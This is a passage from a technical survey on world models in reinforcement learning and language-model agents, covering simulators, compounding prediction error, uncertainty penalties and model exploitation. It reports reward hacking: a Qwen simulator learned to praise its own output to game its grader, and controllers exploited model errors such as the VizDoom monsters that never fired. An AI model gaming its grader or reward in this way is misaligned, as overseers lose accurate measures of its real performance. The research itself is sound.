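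Practice helped much less without instructions that described the hidden state of the environment and added problems such as errors and missing results. On Tool Decathlon, which tests agents on 32 software applications, the score rose from 32.4 to 36.1 with these instructions but fell slightly, to 31.5, without them.

### Predicting a result and mentioning one

Agents often mention consequences in their written reasoning, but this alone does not show that they are planning with a world model. For example, before opening the order page, an agent might write that clicking "Reorder" would fill the cart. It may not have considered any other action, or the prediction may have had no influence on its choice. In an explicit planning loop, the system predicts the outcome of each candidate action and receives those predictions as input when choosing. Researchers can remove the predictions and measure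 the effect, as they did on WebArena-Lite.

A second experiment by the Qwen Team shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The team trained a model to predict what environments return, then trained the same model as an agent. The prediction training raised its scores by 11.3 points on Claw-Eval and 9.0 points on BFCL v4, a test of using software tools. The team attributes this to the agent learning to simulate responses before acting. But it also notes that predicting a computer's output exercises factual knowledge, instruction following and the handling of long texts. Any of these could help an agent even if it doesn't simulate responses.

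Some systems build an explicit loop into their reasoning. Zidan and colleagues describe LCDrive, a driving system that alternates between proposing actions and making latent predictions of their results before it chooses a route. A later section examines whether reasoning learned through model-free training might also contain planning without a separate loop.

### A simulator written as code

Asking a language model for every prediction is slow, and it may answer the same question differently each time. WorldCoder instead uses a language model to write the world model as a program, based on the agent's experience, and then plans with the program. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of an explicit, executable world model.

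The corridor from the first section shows the appeal of using a program as the world model. Its table needs six rows, but a program needs only a few rules: "right" adds 1 to the cell number, "left" subtracts 1, leaving by the side door gives a reward of 5, and leaving by the far door gives a reward of 10. If the far door's position is a variable, the same program works for a corridor of a thousand cells. It gives the same answer every time and does the arithmetic exactly. A person can read it, replay recorded experience through it and find the line that produces a wrong prediction.

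A program can serve as the world model only if a person or a language model can state the environment's rules, which is feasible for a board game or a file system. No short program can predict what a search engine will return for any query, how a customer will reply to an email or how a wet towel will fold. For a robot with a camera, the program would also need to turn images into variables such as "cell 2". A program that reproduces all the recorded experience may still contain a wrong rule for a situation the recordings never covered, and it will apply that rule whenever the situation arises.

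When an environment's code is already available, planning with it may not require rollouts. Zhang and colleagues gave the source code of several games and control tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code and wrote a policy as a second program, which it could test and revise. These policies matched or outperformed those from standard reinforcement learning with much less interaction, and in some tasks Codex needed no trial and error. The finished policy runs without a language model. Because Codex was given the rules, the result does not show that language models can write accurate simulators of unfamiliar environments.

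### Predicting latent states instead of words

The third approach makes its predictions without text or code. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model as both the world model and the policy of an agent called DWELL. The original network stays frozen, and each role has its own adapter, a small set of added, trainable weights.

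DWELL computes its latent state in two ways:

zₜ = update(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ẑₜ = predict(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The first uses the new camera image and the second does not, much like Dreamer's encoder and dynamics predictor. Training reduces the squared distance between ẑₜ and zₜ. Since the model could achieve this by making all latent states identical, Li and colleagues also train zₜ to match features of the image from V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder. A reward predictor learns from states that the model has predicted several steps ahead, because it will have to score such states in imagination.

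As in Dreamer, the policy trains on imagined rollouts of latent states, and the trained agent acts without running them. New experience from the real environment keeps updating the world model.

Li and colleagues compared DWELL with two model-free methods, PPO and GRPO, and with an adapted version of LeWorldModel, a latent world model that learns without the vision-language model's representations. All the methods trained the same vision-language model as the policy and used the same amount of real interaction. The table gives average success rates.

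| Environment | PPO | GRPO | LeWorldModel | DWELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 29% | 21% | 44% | 53% |
| FrozenLake (crossing ice with holes in it) | 22% | 19% | 29% | 51% |
| Navigation from a first-person view | 28% | 73% | 29% | 39% |
| Robot manipulation, four tasks | 7% | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| Household tasks | 6% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

DWELL succeeded in 36% of episodes and GRPO in 28%, averaged over the five environments. Li and colleagues give 38% for DWELL, but their manipulation average of 28% appears to omit the one manipulation task, of four, in which DWELL always failed. Imagination helped most in the two puzzles, where a careless move can ruin the episode. GRPO did far better than DWELL in navigation. Li and colleagues suggest that a navigating agent can already see where to go from its current view, so predicting the future adds little.

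The manipulation results are noisy, since the success rate on a single task often ranged from 0% to nearly 100% across the three training runs. The agent is also small. Without any training on these environments, GPT-4o averaged 55% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 60%. DWELL is better evidence that latent imagination can improve a given vision-language model than that it produces the strongest agent.

### The map inside the taxi model

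These systems all rely on what a language model has learned about its environment, and good output can hide gaps in that knowledge. The first section mentioned a model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan without a consistent street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several such models on taxi routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". Some models learned from shortest paths and others from random walks. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal.

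A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a language model tracks the state of a game. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column with space left is a legal choice. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations from there. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on shortest paths scored 0.10. They also forced the models to take detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The researchers changed individual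 turns and not the street map, although Quanta Magazine reported that they blocked 1% of the streets.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they replaced the encoded position with that of another intersection, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 tests.

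Errors often came from the model's record of where the taxi was on this map. The model encodes more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so the signal for one can interfere with the signal for another. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the true position weakens, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at this one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, success on the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

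This changes the interpretation of the random-walk model, but not of the shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model, which had the poorer map even though it was best at finding the shortest route.

### How often are the predictions right?

The taxi models choose turns, but no planner uses them to predict the result of a given action. Wang and colleagues tested language models directly as simulators, using 31 text games about everyday and scientific situations. They gave GPT-4 the complete state of a game, an action and usually the rules, and asked for the complete next state. For example, if a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action changes the tap, and the running water then fills the cup.

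GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of direct changes and at most 49.7% of the changes the environment then made on its own. When it had to predict both in one step, it was right in at most 59.9% of the cases where something should have changed. It erred mostly on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. On five of the hardest games, four of the researchers averaged 80% on the same task, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

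Training a language model on the task improves its predictions. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the same games and rewarded a model only for correct predictions. This improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 34.7% when the state should stay the same, but by only 8.9% when it should change.

Scores for newer models depend heavily on the grading method. The Qwen Team used a language model to compare each prediction with the real output and award points for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. This grading gives partial credit, and a model can exploit it. During training, the simulator learned to praise its own output, for example by stating that all fields were correct. The researchers stopped this by adding stricter checks.

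*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) has stricter scoring, in which a single wrong value makes the whole prediction fail. Its 1,632 test items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each item, the model sees a history of actions and results and must predict what one more action would return. Saban and colleagues obtained the right answers by running the action in a real program. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. All 20 models failed on 631 of the items.

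Models trained specifically as simulators did not always score well. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 14.5%, and a simulator from Patronus AI, the company that built the benchmark, scored 5.2%. The scores of several Claude models understate their ability because their safeguards against cyberattacks blocked many requests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% overall but about 45% on the items it answered.

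The average over all 20 models depends strongly on how far the effects of an action spread:

| What the action changes | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One object that the action names | 27.1% |
| Two or more objects that the action names | 27.5% |
| At least one object that the action does not name | 5.1% |

GPT-4 had the same weakness with the cup under the tap. In the last row, GPT-6 Astra got 34.3% of the items right, and the next best model got 8.4%. Indirect effects may not be the only reason for the low scores, because nearly all of these items are also long audits with many values to get right.

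One of the audits shows how such a prediction goes wrong. The model has to decide whether to approve changes to some resources, and the answer depends on a number that an ordinary program would keep in a variable but that the history never displays. The opening instructions explain how to calculate with it, and over the next 720 turns, actions set or change it 49 times. On the first request, GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89. Grok 4.6 incorrectly arrived at 262, applied all the rules correctly to that number, and rejected a request that it should have approved.

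GlobeBench always supplies the true history and tests only a single predicted step. In an imagined rollout, a language model has to continue from its own predictions, so a mistake like Grok's would carry over into later steps. Wang and colleagues estimated that if GPT-4 has a 59.9% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

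## Why do imagined futures drift from real ones, and what limits the drift?

After the first step of an imagined rollout, a world model works from its own predictions, so even a model much better than GPT-4 can go wrong over many steps. A prediction three steps ahead, for example, relies on two earlier ones:

ŝₜ₊₃ = f(f(f(sₜ, aₜ), aₜ₊₁), aₜ₊₂).

An error in the first predicted step becomes part of the input to the next. That input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as an image in which a gripper has half merged with a cup. A neural network can be badly wrong about such inputs. Researchers call this growth of error "compounding error", and Zidan and colleagues listed it among the field's persistent challenges in 2026.

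If a model predicts 99% of steps correctly, its errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, then the chance that an n-step rollout is entirely correct is 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.86 for 15 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.13 for 200.

### When errors fade and when they grow

This calculation overestimates the drift if the environment makes different states converge. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so a model that misplaces it by a centimetre can still predict where it stops. Small differences grow instead when a pencil is balanced on its tip, because a tiny change in its angle determines which way it falls.

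In a simple version of both cases, the environment multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ at each step, and the model adds a new error of 0.01. If ρ = 0.5, the total error levels off at 0.02. After 50 steps, the total error reaches 0.5 if ρ = 1 and about 11.6 if ρ = 1.1.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on a small artificial system in which they could set this factor. In clearly stable systems, the error soon reached a steady level. The error rose quickly as the factor approached 1 and grew too fast to plot when the factor exceeded 1. Across their experiments, the environment's own dynamics affected long-range error more than the type of model did.

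The 99% figure can also be too optimistic, because it describes situations like those in the training data, and a policy that improves will visit new ones. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured a model's error as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error rose, though more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

### From prediction error to value error

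For an agent, the important question is how far a wrong model can distort its estimates of value. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a limit. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

V is a policy's value in the real environment, and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability has ε_T = 0.02.

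The first term covers wrong rewards. An error of ε_R at every step adds up to ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ε_R / (1 − γ). The second term covers wrong next states. At each step, a share ε_T / 2 of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and from there the return can be wrong by up to 1 / (1 − γ), the largest return possible. This can happen at every step, so the factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears a second time. The numerator includes γ because a wrong next state affects only later rewards.

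The discount factor γ matters a great deal because the second term grows with the square of 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that count. The table shows the limits for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
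| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The lemma is useless in the last row, because two values between 0 and 1,000 cannot differ by 9,990. Its usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and imagined distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T / 2)ᵗ, which here is 0.99ᵗ, the same formula as in the simple calculation above. They arrive at

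|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T / 2)).

They also prove that this limit can't be improved without further assumptions, by giving an example that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. This transition error has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

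Both limits compare how a single policy performs in the model and in reality. If an agent follows its model's best policy in reality, it can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice these limits. The limits also require the model's error to stay below ε_R and ε_T in every state. This isn't guaranteed for a learned model in states where it had no data, so the practical remedies either keep rollouts short or keep the agent close to the states in the training data.

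### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which stops each imagined rollout early. MBPO picks a random state from the agent's real experience, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and stores the result as training data for SAC, a model-free algorithm. Sutton's Dyna corresponds to k = 1. Like Dreamer's rollouts, MBPO's start from many moments in past episodes, so together they can cover a long task while each stays short.

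On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues then varied the rollout length, k, on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when it made a similar number of policy updates per real step without imagined data, so the imagined data helped.

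In their theory, the best value of k was at first 0, which means not using the model at all. Imagined steps became worthwhile in the formula only after they replaced its worst-case assumption about unfamiliar policies with the slower growth of error they had measured.

MBPO saves real experience but uses more computation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, plus a large number of model rollouts. A short rollout also relies on the value function for everything after step k, and the value function has its own errors. A fixed k also sets the same rollout length for every state, although a model may be reliable for 50 steps from one state and for none from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model seems trustworthy.

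### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

To find out where a model is reliable, researchers often train an ensemble, which is several networks that learn from the same recordings but start with different random weights. The networks learn to make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions often differ elsewhere. An ensemble takes several times as much computation as one model, and its networks can still all make the same wrong prediction.

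Such a warning matters most in offline learning, where the agent cannot discover an error by acting. *MOReL*, a method from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), trains four models and calculates the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If the four models' predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. A policy trained in this altered model learns to stay where the four models agree. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable detector of unknown states, a policy's value in the altered model cannot be much higher than its real value.

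Without HALT, the same kind of training as MOReL's often produced good policies, but on three of the four simulated robots their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With HALT, MOReL's performance rose almost steadily.

*MOPO*, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), lets the rollout continue but reduces its reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and u is the uncertainty. MOPO measures u by the largest spread that any network in its ensemble predicts for the next step. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 6 and 6.5, so the agent prefers the second action. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 6.75, so it prefers the first. If λu is always large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors,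 the penalised return can't exceed the real one. In practice, u is only an estimate and researchers have to choose λ.

Yu and colleagues tested whether this lets an agent go beyond its recordings without its imagined futures drifting too far from real ones. In one test, the recordings showed Ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. In another, the recordings showed HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the new task was to jump while running. The table compares MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty. The last two rows come from D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

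| Test | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant at an angle (return) | 14 | 2,531 |
| HalfCheetah jumping (return) | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed-quality data with expert runs (score) | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Hopper, mixed-quality data with expert runs (score) | 56.0 | 23.7 |

On both new tasks, MOPO also beat the best episode in the recordings. But on the dataset in the last row, it did far worse than simply copying the recorded actions, which scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports more generally that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when its data contain examples of it.

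MOReL averaged 64.4 across 12 D4RL datasets, and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, but MOPO scored higher on all four for HalfCheetah. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the averages do not show that MOReL's hard stop is better than MOPO's gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground.

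Caution also makes the agent depend on its data. MOReL reached a return of 6,028 on HalfCheetah with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only 2,698 with the same amount of data from a random policy. Researchers still use the approach, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train real robots.

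### Replanning after each observation

Model-predictive control also limits drift. The agent replans after every real observation, so errors build up only within each plan, not over the whole task. Lambert and colleagues note that most planners of this kind look 20 to 30 steps ahead. If a model is right on 99% of steps, a 25-step plan is entirely right with probability 0.78, however long the task lasts.

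Replanning requires a new search at every step. It also does not help during practice in imagination, where no real observations arrive. A new observation removes the error that has built up but does not correct the model, so if the model is wrong about what happens when the gripper touches the cup, every new plan contains the same mistake.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) shows that a planner can earn less reward even when its model's predictions are no less accurate. The planner, PETS, replans with the cross-entropy method. It had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and earned a reward of 176. Lambert and colleagues then searched for small changes to the last layer of its model that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood score on test data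 improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same before and after, except at one peak around step 25.

### When better prediction does not give better control

Lambert and colleagues call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Training selects the network weights θ that make recorded transitions as probable as possible, while the planner selects actions that maximise predicted reward:

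- Training: maximise the sum of log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps.
- Planning: maximise the expected sum of r(s, a) over the imagined steps.

The first sum does not include reward, so an error counts the same whether or not a decision depends on it. Suppose one model of a mountain road misplaces everything by 1 centimetre, and another is perfect along 99% of the road but misplaces the edge by 50 centimetres along the rest. The second model has half the average error, but a car that relies on it may drive off the road.

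The weakened pole-balancing model came from a deliberate search, but Lambert and colleagues also found a mismatch between accuracy and reward in ordinary training. They collected 1,000 models for the pole task and 2,400 for HalfCheetah and compared each model's accuracy with the reward it earned. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward. In the pole task, control also began to worsen while the model's error on test data was still slowly falling.

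Giving more weight to transitions near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Training only on points very close to the path made control worse, because the model had learned too little about how to recover from small deviations. MuZero avoids part of the mismatch by training its model directly on rewards and values, but that model transfers poorly to new rewards.

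### How far Dreamer 4's model stays accurate

Hafner and colleagues reduced drift in Dreamer 4 by using short rollouts, penalizing departures from recorded behaviour, and changing the model itself. Many generators learn to predict the difference between a clean image and the noise they start from. This target contains the noise, so the network has to produce fine, irregular detail, and small errors in that detail can build up from frame to frame. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame instead. When it generates a long video, it also adds slight noise to the earlier frames it uses as context, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

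Hafner and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured the Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) after each. The first row is the four-step model with shortcut training.

| Change, added to those above | Video distance | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps with shortcut training | 329 | 9.1 |
| Predict the clean frame | 326 | 9.1 |
| Measure the training error on the clean frame | 151 | 9.1 |
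| Give more weight to less noisy frames | 102 | 9.1 |
| Alternate short and long training sequences | 80 | 9.1 |
| Look back in time in only one layer out of four | 70 | 18.9 |
| Three further changes to the architecture | 91 | 28.9 |
| Use four times as many vectors per frame | 57 | 21.4 |

Predicting the clean frame made almost no difference until the training error was also measured as a distance between clean frames. The finished architecture scored 57, but a worse 124 with the older kind of prediction and error, so the benefit did not depend on the order of the changes.

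The measure can miss inconsistencies between different parts of a video. Hafner and colleagues had each model generate 1,024 videos of 20 seconds, then cut them into pieces of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, before comparing them with real recordings. This shows whether the picture is still sharp and plausible late in a video, but a house that turns into a tree between two pieces may not affect the distance. Adding extra "register" tokens to the architecture left the distance at 91, even though the researchers could see that it made the videos more consistent over time.

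The test in which a person completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model is closer to what an agent needs, because the model has to respond correctly to hundreds of actions in a row. Each task started from the same image in every model. In the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model, the player could complete tasks such as placing torches and opening a door. The player completed none of the 16 tasks in the small version of Oasis or in another model, Lucid.

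Dreamer 4's main limit is still its 9.6-second memory, although earlier Minecraft models had only 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. If a player turns away from a house for longer than 9.6 seconds, the model has to generate what stands there without any record of the house. An experienced player needs 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 125 times as long as the model's memory.

The player was also trying to complete the tasks and had no reason to look for mistakes in the model. A policy trained in the model repeats whatever earns reward there, including actions that work only because the model is wrong.

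## How do a model's errors change what the agent pursues?

An agent that learns or plans with a world model repeats actions that the model scores too high and abandons actions that the model scores too low, so the errors that shape its behaviour are mostly overestimates. In the worst case, the agent finds actions that score well only because the model is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. This can happen even if the model is right on average, because the agent compares many plans and picks the one that the model scores highest.

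### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose every plan open to an agent has a true value of 0. The model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans compared | Average estimate of the best-looking plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
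| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options such as investments by their estimated value. The row with three plans is their example.

The agent loses nothing here, because no plan was better than the one it chose. But suppose one more plan is really worth 1, and the model estimates it with the same kind of error. The good plan has the highest estimate about 32% of the time against 10 worthless plans, but only about 2% of the time against 1,000. Searching more plans therefore makes the imagined result better and the real result worse. The effect is weaker when the plans differ more in real value. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007 because of a simulation mistake, but this pattern remained.

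In a real planner, plans with similar actions share many of the same errors, so the 9,000 imagined rollouts of a cross-entropy search give far fewer than 9,000 independent chances of an error that inflates a plan's score. But the search samples each round around the best-scoring plans from the last, so if a plan scored well because of an error, the next round tries more plans like it. MuZero's policy prior counteracts this by keeping the search near familiar actions.

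Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. A paper from the following year also used this approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If the real values of plans centre on 0 with standard deviation σ_v, and the estimate has an error with standard deviation σ_e, the corrected value is

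estimate × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

With σ_v = 1, a plan's estimate of 3 with an error of 2 falls to 0.6, while another plan's estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5 falls only to 1.6. The agent now prefers the second plan because its estimate is more reliable, even though it was originally lower. The uncertainty penalties in the previous section have a similar effect and also require knowing how large the error is.

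### The monsters that never fired

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom experiment, in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of frames the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the game counts as solved at an average score of 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision network V and the memory network M on recordings of random play, as in their racing experiment, but M also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame. M could therefore replace the game completely, and an evolution strategy selected controllers by how long they survived in M's simulation. From the recordings alone, M learned to stop the player at the walls and to keep several fireballs on course at once.

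The learned model, M, made errors, such as failing to keep the number of monsters consistent. In early runs, the evolution strategy found a controller whose movements kept the imagined monsters from ever firing in some episodes. Its movements could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form, but neither effect occurs in the real game.

Two features of the experiment made these tricks easier to find. M had learned only from random play, so a controller that behaved differently could reach situations where M had little data. The controller also received M's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to the game engine's memory.

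*World Models* added randomness to the simulation to make errors in its learned model, M, harder for the agent to exploit. The temperature, τ, controls how the simulation samples from M's mixture of possible next latent states. Suppose M gives "no fireball" a probability of 80% and "fireball" 20%. If the simulation raises both to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to 1, the chance of a fireball is 20% at τ = 1 and 23% at τ = 1.15. At τ = 0.1, it is about one in a million.

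Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one on 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any way of moving earned a nearly perfect score. Training gave the controller no reason to learn to dodge, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random play.

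Adding randomness helped for two reasons. First, fireballs appeared in the imagined game, so the controller benefited from dodging. Second, a trick that depends on steering M through a precise series of hidden states tends to fail when those states change at random, while dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training.

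Too much randomness hurt because the imagined player could die through bad luck however well it dodged, which made it harder to tell good controllers from bad ones. The controller trained at a randomness setting of 1.30 had a lower average score than the one trained at 1.15, but its real scores were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 frames compared with 556.

The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a researcher going by them, without access to the real game, would have picked a temperature of 0.10, which had the worst real score.

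### When is a model exploitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a definition that separates exploitation from mere optimism. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies, π and π′, in the wrong order:

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′), but J(π) < J(π′).

Here Ĵ is a policy's expected return in the model and J is its expected return in the real environment. A model that adds 100 to every return is far too optimistic, but it isn't exploitable, because the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

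The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The theorem shows only that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training will find that pair. The paper's definition of exploitation resembles an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward but badly on the intended one. Certain conditions rule out reward hacking for some finite sets of policies, but the paper finds no such conditions for model exploitation. Under a looser definition, it derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid exploitation, which supports using short rollouts.

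Recent robot experiments show that a policy trained in a learned model sometimes learns to exploit the model's errors. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained video world models on recordings of robots playing on their own, then used such models to improve robot policies. In several comparison runs, the policy partly collapsed into actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality but earned high reward in the model. Results in the model improved while real success fell. The paper recommends testing on the real robot to decide when to stop training, or penalising departures from the original policy, as Dreamer 4 does.

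Another remedy is to update the model as the policy changes, because a fixed model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model.

Planners do not always exploit their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) introduces a planner that adjusts actions by gradient descent to maximise their imagined return, which should make it good at finding actions whose return the model overestimates. Yet on a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over 30 test episodes. The researchers attribute this to the short horizon and replanning at every step, but acknowledge that their models may be less accurate in other environments.

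### False events and false rewards

How an error changes the agent depends on which part of the system contains it. In this section, a wrong belief is a false prediction in the agent's model or value estimates. A wrong goal is a score that would rank futures wrongly even if the agent predicted every event correctly. A habit is a tendency that continues after the error that caused it is gone. All three terms describe parts of a program, whether or not it has a mind.

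In VizDoom, the agent's goal, to survive, was correct throughout, but it had a wrong belief about events because M predicted that certain movements would stop the fireballs. The controller's weights also stored those movements as a habit. Repairing M would not have taught the controller to dodge, so the habit would have remained until someone retrained it. An agent that plans each action using only the model has no such habit, because its next plan uses the repaired model.

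The error can also be in the predicted reward. Suppose the corridor table from the first section predicts 20 for the side door instead of 5. The agent prefers this to the 8.1 it expects from the far door, so it goes left. It receives 5, corrects the entry and goes right the next time. An offline agent never receives the 5, so the entry stays wrong. The false prediction is a wrong belief about the environment, but it affects the agent's choices as a wrong goal would, because the agent has no other measure of success.

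An error in a video model can produce a false reward. If the model generates a video in which a cup jumps into the gripper, a reward model that detects held cups will register a success, and the policy learns to repeat whatever it did just before. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses this problem in robot policies by adding a network that estimates how badly each part of an imagined rollout departs from reality. The method gives unreliable rollouts less weight in training and penalizes the worst segments.

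### Values from places that do not exist

An agent can also learn a false value from a state it can never visit. Suppose the corridor agent's model wrongly predicts that going left from cell 2 leads to an alcove. Because the alcove doesn't exist, the agent has never visited it, and its value function still assigns it an arbitrary starting value of 20. When planning, the agent then calculates a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18 for going left from cell 2, while going right is worth 9. Going right from cell 1 now seems worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

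The agent therefore goes right from cell 1 and left from cell 2, which in reality takes it back to cell 1. As long as planning keeps restoring the value of 18, the agent walks back and forth and never reaches either door. Because it can't get to the alcove, it can't discover that the alcove is worthless.

Suppose someone removes the alcove from the model and the agent then learns only from real steps, replacing each old value completely. The value of going left from cell 2 falls from 18 to 14.6, 11.8, 9.6 and finally 7.8. The agent takes the wrong turn four more times before that value drops below 9, even though the alcove is no longer in the model. With the smaller learning steps that are usual in practice, it would keep taking the wrong turn for longer.

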